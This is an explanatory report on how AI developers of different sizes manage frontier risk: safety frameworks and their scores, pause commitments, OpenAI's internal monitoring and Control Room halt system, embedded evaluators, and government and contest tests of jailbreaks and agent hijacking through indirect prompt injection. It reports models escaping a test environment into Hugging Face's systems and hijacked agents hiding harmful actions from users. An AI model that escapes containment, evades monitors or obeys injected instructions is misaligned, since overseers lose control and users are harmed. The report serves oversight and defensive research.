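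Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI also scored the twelve published frameworks, rating each from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. They assessed only the frameworks, partly so that larger companies would not gain an advantage by publishing more papers and model cards.

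The table sets their scores beside how many of the nine standard elements *Common Elements* found in each framework.

| Company | Elements present (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
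| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Six companies have all nine elements, but their scores range from 18% to 34%. Much of the difference comes from how specific their promises are. Google DeepMind, for instance, covers more kinds of risk than Meta but lost points for phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

The bottom three companies are Magic, Naver and Cohere, so developers well behind the frontier tend to have less thorough plans. This may be partly justified, because the criteria are the same for every company, and one whose models can't help with automated AI research has less need of a detailed plan for it. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It excludes risks from autonomous AI because it considers the research on them immature.

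That is a defensible choice for a company that sells modest models to businesses, since a developer doesn't need protection against abilities that its models lack. But it does need some way of noticing when they acquire them, and *Common Elements* does not list Cohere among the companies with capability thresholds. Without one, Cohere has no published point at which its models would be capable enough to need a different plan.

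### What the companies could copy from each other

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

The room for improvement varies by subject. In governance, which includes audits and decision-making authority, the combined best practices reached 75%, while the median was 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the combined best practices reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist, because banks and nuclear operators have used them for decades, but that nobody has yet worked out how to set a measurable limit on the risk from an AI model. If so, a small developer could copy much of its governance from other companies but would have to wait for a way to set risk limits.

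On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). This is encouraging, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with weaker models may also find it easy to write ambitious promises because nobody expects them to act on those promises soon.

The 54% figure measures written commitments. It doesn't show whether a company could keep all of them at once, or how much safer its models would be if it did. A framework can get full marks for having thresholds even if they are too high to identify a dangerous model.

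### Anthropic and G42, clause by clause

G42 had the highest score of any company outside the two leading labs, so it is a useful comparison with Anthropic. It is small only in the sense that its models are well behind the frontier. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to look at the clauses instead of relying on the score. Anthropic's column describes the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

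| Clause | Anthropic | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Enables someone with introductory biology to develop a weapon, or helps design far more damaging new ones |
| Other dangers covered | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Cyberattacks |
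| Executive in charge | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions | Several related roles |
| Internal challenge | Asks for feedback, with no standing committee | An AI Governance Board |
| Reports to leaders | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Detailed test results at least every six months |
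| Outside audit | About once a year, on whether it followed procedure | Once a year, on whether it complied with the framework |
| Oversight beyond the board | A separate trust, which receives the reports | None |
| Information for government | Tells the US government if a model needs stronger protections | Gives more detailed information to the UAE government |

G42 and Anthropic set nearly the same biological thresholds. G42 commits more firmly to outside audits and has a standing body that can question management. Anthropic covers more dangers and has a named officer approve decisions. At both companies, auditors would mainly check whether the company did what its document requires, rather than whether the safeguards work.

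The same clauses also cost the two companies very different amounts. Anthropic's best models are close to such thresholds or past them, so its clauses can delay a product worth billions of dollars. G42's models are further away, so it can promise strict measures at the same threshold for years before they cost it anything.

Magic, a very small coding start-up, has published a framework that describes the dangers of AI models as well as a large company could. A model crosses its biological threshold if it would let a non-expert produce a viable pandemic agent or an expert produce a new biological threat. The framework also covers cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that copy themselves, a longer list than G42's. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for these dangers before releasing a frontier coding model. But it said much less about who would check its work. Its framework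 lacks commitments on elicitation and on halting a release, and it scored zero for internal audit.

### DeepSeek's new policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, so the July Index's statement that it has no framework is out of date. This is the most important change since the Index. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

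*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that before releasing a model, DeepSeek will assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek will then assign the model to one of three tiers in each area of risk. A model that is mediocre overall can still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
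|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, with a documented margin of safety below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. The closed American labs have less need for such a rule in their published frameworks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*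 (凤凰网, 2026).

The policy answers Mistral's complaint fairly well, since it shows that an open-weight developer can write a framework suited to open weights. But its tiers depend on what other developers have released. If another company published a model that gave real help with biological weapons, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be in L1 and need only the normal assessment. DeepSeek could argue that its release adds little risk when a more dangerous model is already available. If several developers reasoned this way, though, the level of danger they all treated as ordinary would rise with each release.

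DeepSeek's policy also depends heavily on people inside the company. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety analysis for L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as security, law, product and management, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek does promise that future model cards will list the risks it evaluated and explain why it released the model. Once some of these cards are published, the policy should be easier to check than most.

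### Weaker promises to pause

The leading labs' frameworks have become longer and more detailed, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Each had made some promise to stop if a model approached a danger threshold before adequate safeguards were in place.

Anthropic's change is the clearest. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. According to the Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers were more critical of Anthropic than its grade might suggest, and one said its retreat had undermined frameworks across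 the industry.

Companies that give a reason for not pausing alone cite competition. They argue that a careful company that stopped alone would lose its lead to less careful ones without making the world safer. A coordinated pause would avoid this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option of one, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support it. But they want well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. They have not said what would trigger the pause or who would judge when it could end.

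The competition argument has some force. A company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and if pressure would make it break a promise to stop, withdrawing the promise in advance may be more honest. But each company can use its rivals to justify weakening its commitments. If every company weakens its framework when a rival does, the least careful serious competitor sets the standard for all of them.

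Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, says that companies are now planning to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the documents, since a company that promises only to consider a pause might still pause. Two of the companies recently slowed down. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, as 刘 reports. Outsiders could not have counted on either decision, and neither company has promised to do the same next time.

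xAI provides an example of the opposite problem, in which a company had a written commitment and didn't follow it. Its framework promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final version in August, those thresholds were gone.

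These conditional promises also mean that near-frontier developers can affect safety at the frontier. If OpenAI or Anthropic may relax its requirements because a serious competitor has weaker ones, it could cite the lack of a framework at a company like Alibaba as a reason to do so. Relaxing them would be harder to justify if that competitor had a strict and credible plan.

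## What do large labs do inside the company and after release that small ones do not?

A safety framework has little effect unless someone in the company can see what a model is doing and has the authority to stop it. Frontier labs now have monitoring systems, halt procedures and investigators for this purpose, though their model cards barely mention them. Much of this work concerns models the public can't use yet.

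The fullest recent account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. OpenAI had tightened its rules after its models escaped a test environment in July and got into Hugging Face's systems.

### Using a model before its release

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

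| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, who train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, who use it for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations |

Alignment here means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. A classifier is a program that checks requests or actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

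OpenAI says that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A model at this stage hasn't finished its safety training, and it takes a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually. Researchers may also use it on a larger scale than customers would, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

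A model gets much more access when OpenAI deploys it internally. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and source code, so a mistake could damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it would behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch.

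The classifiers that guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons apply to employees as well as the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this is 20% of the cost of the monitored work, not of everything OpenAI runs. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm was false, the flagged process stops.

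Some evidence suggests that this kind of monitoring helps. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved, with a new monitor that could pause the session and alert the user. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI chose tasks in which it already knew the model had misbehaved, so the test can't measure how much misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

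Most of these internal rules seem to be voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, applies to released models. It covers internal use in only some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

### Who can stop a run?

OpenAI used to depend on individual research programs having their own way to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research job that uses a model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how it works:

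1. A monitoring system flags a job and sends its identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking them each time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, which include all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

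People can take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. When a research model got limited internet access in September, the monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

A lab can also have a halt system without settling who has the authority to use it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees decisions at each stage, but the company's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

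In August, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. One reason, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The halt shows that OpenAI's executives are willing to pause a valuable project, but not that anyone else at the company could make them do so.

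A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of earlier misbehaviour. This would make it harder to continue a run by default, because the team would have to show why it should go on, whereas a halt system stops a run only after someone notices a problem. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still developing the framework for them.

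### Outside assessors inside the labs

Outside reviewers usually see what the company decides to send them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a copy with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That is good access by the usual standards, but it still depended partly on METR knowing what to ask.

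In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

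Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples. Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of these categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

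That last right is valuable because redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

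Some critics doubt that METR can hold a lab to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

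Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have government backing, and METR can only publish. The social ties are also a problem, especially when readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. Still, a public report from someone who has been inside the company is much better than the company's word alone. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) also supports METR's financial independence from Anthropic, reporting that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

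Accenture, a consulting company that is also evaluating Anthropic, does get paid for its work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

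Near-frontier developers have had much less of this scrutiny. Meta is an exception, having joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot in early 2026, in which METR examined the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of DeepSeek and Alibaba models as having no company involvement. METR could test those models because their weights were published, but it could not learn from the weights which unreleased models a company uses or what it lets them do.

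### Finding misuse after release

Filters check each request as it arrives, so they can miss a harmful project that someone splits into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI therefore also investigates afterwards. 日本時事新聞 reports that AI agents and human reviewers look for accounts involved in cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, or attempts to copy a model through distillation, and for cases where the model itself misbehaved. Investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps when someone spreads the work between them or returns under a new name after a ban.

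Some abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders, and a company can offer these to a smaller group. OpenAI has two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, and it vets applicants.

OpenAI also regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the company's strengths. These reports can warn other developers about groups that may try their services next. But they cover only the misuse that the company caught, so a long report could mean that its service attracts many criminals or that its investigators are good at finding them.

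Bug bounties pay outsiders to find faults. They traditionally cover security flaws, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's data. Meta's bounty program also covers factors that contribute to catastrophic risk. This is one of the few areas where the Institute singles Meta out for praise.

OpenAI's policy is to investigate safeguard failures even if nobody was harmed, and to tell the public about them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree about publishing it, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

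### Governance at the other companies

The Institute's July 2026 Index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba got a D-, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F.

Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. Meta's case shows why how companies treat people who raise concerns needs its own indicator. Its written policy was reasonable, but reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

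The Institute found no published whistleblower policy or clear governance structure at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It also told Mistral to publish a governance structure. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions.

Of these five companies, only Z.ai answered the Institute's survey. Not answering probably lowered the others' grades, because 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing, and much of a company's whistleblowing policy may be in documents that only employees see. But Z.ai still got an F, and Alibaba did slightly better without answering. DeepSeek's grade also predates its December policy, which gives an ethics committee a say in its riskier open releases.

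Where a company is based may explain part of the gap. The Institute thinks the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own choices, and it criticises them for leaving the hardest questions to the government. Chinese regulation can't explain the grades of Mistral or xAI.

There is less evidence from smaller companies, but it is more encouraging. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Writer and AI21 scored at least as well as OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring after release. Their scores show that a company far smaller than OpenAI can describe its monitoring process, but not how many people do the monitoring or how much misuse they find.

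Neither index includes companies as small as the coding start-up Magic, so the indexes can't show whether such companies usually publish a security contact, name someone responsible for safety or have a process for handling incidents.

### Which practices does a small developer need?

The differences depend mostly on what each developer controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, businesses that offer AI products, and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in spreading responsibility beyond the labs, but the principle is sensible because a company that only hosts someone else's model can't retrain it, and a developer that only publishes weights can't close users' accounts.

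Frontier labs have the greatest need for strict rules on internal use, because their employees may be the first people to use a model with some new ability, before anyone knows how it behaves or has prepared for the harm it could do. Two people who fine-tune GLM-5.2 aren't in that position, because the original model is already public. They still shouldn't give it their passwords and leave it running overnight, but neither should any other business that uses an AI agent.

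Near-frontier developers such as Z.ai fall between the large labs and the small ones. By the time Z.ai trains a model, people may have had six months to get used to American models with similar abilities. But Z.ai can't infer from a model's abilities whether it will follow instructions. It needs to test that before giving the model access to the company's code, even if it needs less elaborate isolation than OpenAI.

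A central halt system is also mainly for companies running many jobs at once. A university group with one cluster can shut down the job itself, but it needs someone who has the authority to do this and can be reached at weekends.

Embedded assessors are most useful at companies that keep a lot secret. The K2 Team has published so much about its models that an outside researcher can examine most of what matters without working on site in Abu Dhabi. At a closed lab, the same researcher would need the company's permission for almost all of it.

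Even a tiny company may need to monitor for misuse, because anyone who sells access to a capable model can attract people whom a larger service has banned. A small host will see fewer accounts than OpenAI and find it harder to recognise an organised group, but it can still investigate complaints and close accounts. A developer that only uploads weights has no users to monitor, but it can at least provide an address for reporting dangerous faults and warn people who download the model if someone finds one.

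Whistleblowing may be harder in a small company than in a large one. A company of ten people can write a whistleblowing policy quickly, but if an employee reports the founder anonymously, the others will probably guess who it was. Everyone senior enough to investigate may also answer to the founder. Employees of small developers therefore need to be able to report to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an independent board member.

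## How well do the safeguards work when outsiders test them?

Outsiders can test a company's safeguards by trying to misuse its models. The American government does this through CAISI, and the British government through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Their tests cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get round the model's refusals. In agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or document that someone else's AI agent will read. The agent resists the attack if it ignores those instructions and keeps following its user's.

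### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gives unusually detailed safeguard results for a near-frontier model. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with several Claude Opus models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or agent security.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, asked plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without the jailbreak |
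| Exploit development | 10 long tasks in which the model works as an agent, for up to 300 turns | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, scored for compliance and detail but not accuracy | Answered more than the US models and fewer than the other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with public attacks | A simulated office with email, calendar and documents, and the best of 31 known attacks | Never hijacked |
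| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated system that looks for attacks suited to each model | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models |

GLM-5.2's cyber refusals depended on whether the user admitted to a harmful purpose. If the request looked like an ordinary technical task, the model would work on an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for as long as the test lasted. Real attackers have no reason to reveal their purpose, so these refusals probably offer little protection against competent ones.

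It isn't clear that a model should refuse all such work, though, because security staff also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. A company that hosts its model can offer this ability only to vetted customers, as OpenAI does through Daybreak. Z.ai can't do that for people who download GLM-5.2, so it must either help everyone or train the model to refuse everyone.

In both cyber and biology, public jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. An attacker might get the model to answer and still learn less than from a plain request, so a count of refusals alone makes the jailbreak results look worse than they were.

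GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is encouraging, but CAISI says only that the model is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Developers can train their models against public attacks. Tailored attacks are harder to prepare for, and CAISI ran them on only one attacker task, through one route into the system.

### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a few days after its release on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot had not yet published the weights. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

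Kimi K3 was much less capable at exploiting software flaws than the best American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the benchmark's most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code they like, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

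The simulated attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The lack of refusals matters because Kimi K3 can sometimes carry out the attack it is asked to perform, at least against a small and poorly defended network.

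These preliminary tests have fairly serious limits. Because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber evaluations, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path deliberately built in. The assessment has no results for openly malicious requests, biology questions or hijacking, so it can't show whether Kimi K3's other safeguards are better or worse than GLM-5.2's.

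It also doesn't compare Kimi K3's refusals with those of the American models. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The published scores therefore show that Kimi K3 is less capable, not that its rivals are better protected.

### Earlier tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and found much larger safeguard failures than in a comparison group of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

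CAISI did not present these results neutrally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This framing doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to look for results from other sources. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that a later DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, gave harmful answers to 11.67% of requests without a jailbreak and 45.33% with one. Claude models stayed close to zero in both conditions.

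Governments have run few comparable tests since. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capabilities and political censorship but reported no results on safeguards. The GLM-5.2 assessment is the best later evidence on Chinese open-weight models, and it suggests that at least one developer has done considerably better than DeepSeek did in 2025. However, CAISI used different tests and newer attacks for GLM-5.2, so the difference between the two sets of percentages is not a valid measure of progress.

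### Frontier models fail too

The largest public test of hijacking was a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI and several leading labs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and hid it from its user. For instance, an assistant checking someone's email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

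CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked all 13 models at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually succeeded in every scenario they tried with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 of 37 with Opus 4.5.

Even a 0.5% success rate matters, because 200 attempts of similar quality would produce about one success, and a busy agent may read thousands of emails and web pages a day. But the participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while most real attackers would know much less.

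After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on each model, and added two models that had not taken part. Some of the results were:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 45% |
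| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | Open | 53% |

These rates somewhat exaggerate the differences, because the collection contains more attacks that had worked on the weaker models. Still, Moonshot's open-weight model did better than closed models from Google and Amazon, which are much larger companies. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest itself, where attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against Moonshot's model.

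More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to hijacking, and with 13 models it could easily be chance. They think a model's family and training matter more. Google more than halved its failure rate between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which fits this explanation.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies helped design the scenarios, so the contest wasn't fully independent of the labs it tested. The organisers did hide the models' names from participants, so opinions of each company are less likely to explain the rankings.

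Closed models show a similar spread in how well they resist jailbreaks. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. They found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks and could find them even in the best-defended systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, but that some took seven hours to break, compared with ten minutes six months earlier.

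That is a valuable improvement even though the attacker succeeds in both cases. Seven hours will put off most casual users, and on a hosted service it gives the company time to notice a suspicious account and close it. Davies attributes the progress to investment in safeguards and found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. A frontier lab can afford that investment more easily than a small developer, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that money alone doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

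### Why the American models had an advantage

CAISI's GLM-5.2 safeguard tests favour the American models because the Claude and GPT models had their system-level safeguards switched on, while the open-weight models had only their trained refusals. The results therefore can't show whether Z.ai is worse than OpenAI at training a model to refuse.

Size, country and release policy also overlap here, as they do in much of the public evidence. The closed models in these comparisons are American and the open-weight ones are Chinese, so testing more pairs like these wouldn't show which factor matters.

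An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much filters alone can affect a result. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) examined several versions of the same underlying model. One benchmark measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
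| All public safeguards on | 100% |
| Early version, biology filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, biology filters off | 100% |
| No biology safeguards at all | 0% |

Someone who tested only the public version would have given it a perfect score and missed that the underlying model hardly ever refused without its filters. The gap between the two, almost 98 percentage points, had nothing to do with the developer's size or nationality. It is larger than the 86-point gap CAISI found between DeepSeek and the American models under a jailbreak in 2025, but the two tests measure different things, and most models probably depend less on their filters than this one did.

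After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version before releasing the model publicly. SecureBio argues that trained refusals still matter when a service has good filters, because someone may bypass the filters or the company may switch them off for trusted customers.

### What publishing the weights removes

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up filters, monitoring and recall. Losing recall may matter most, because nobody can call back a file that thousands of people have downloaded, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. If OpenAI had published the weights of the early GPT-6.2 Astra, its later correction would not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

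Trained refusals are the only remaining safeguard, and they do little to stop a determined attacker. UK AISI says that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply. Once one skilled person has done this and uploaded the altered model, others need only download it. The Combating Terrorism Center found that altered models of this kind had almost no guardrails.

For this reason, CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 misuse results a lower bound. It left the model's refusals in place and tested what people could get just by changing how they worded their requests. The results still help in judging the risk from casual users, who may never look for an altered copy, but someone planning a serious attack has much more reason to find one.

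Resistance to hijacking holds up better than refusals of malicious requests after a model is published. The person running the model is the potential victim, so they have no reason to remove a protection that keeps strangers from taking over their agent. The attacker usually can't alter the model, only the emails and documents it reads. GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking tests are therefore likely to matter more in practice than its refusals.

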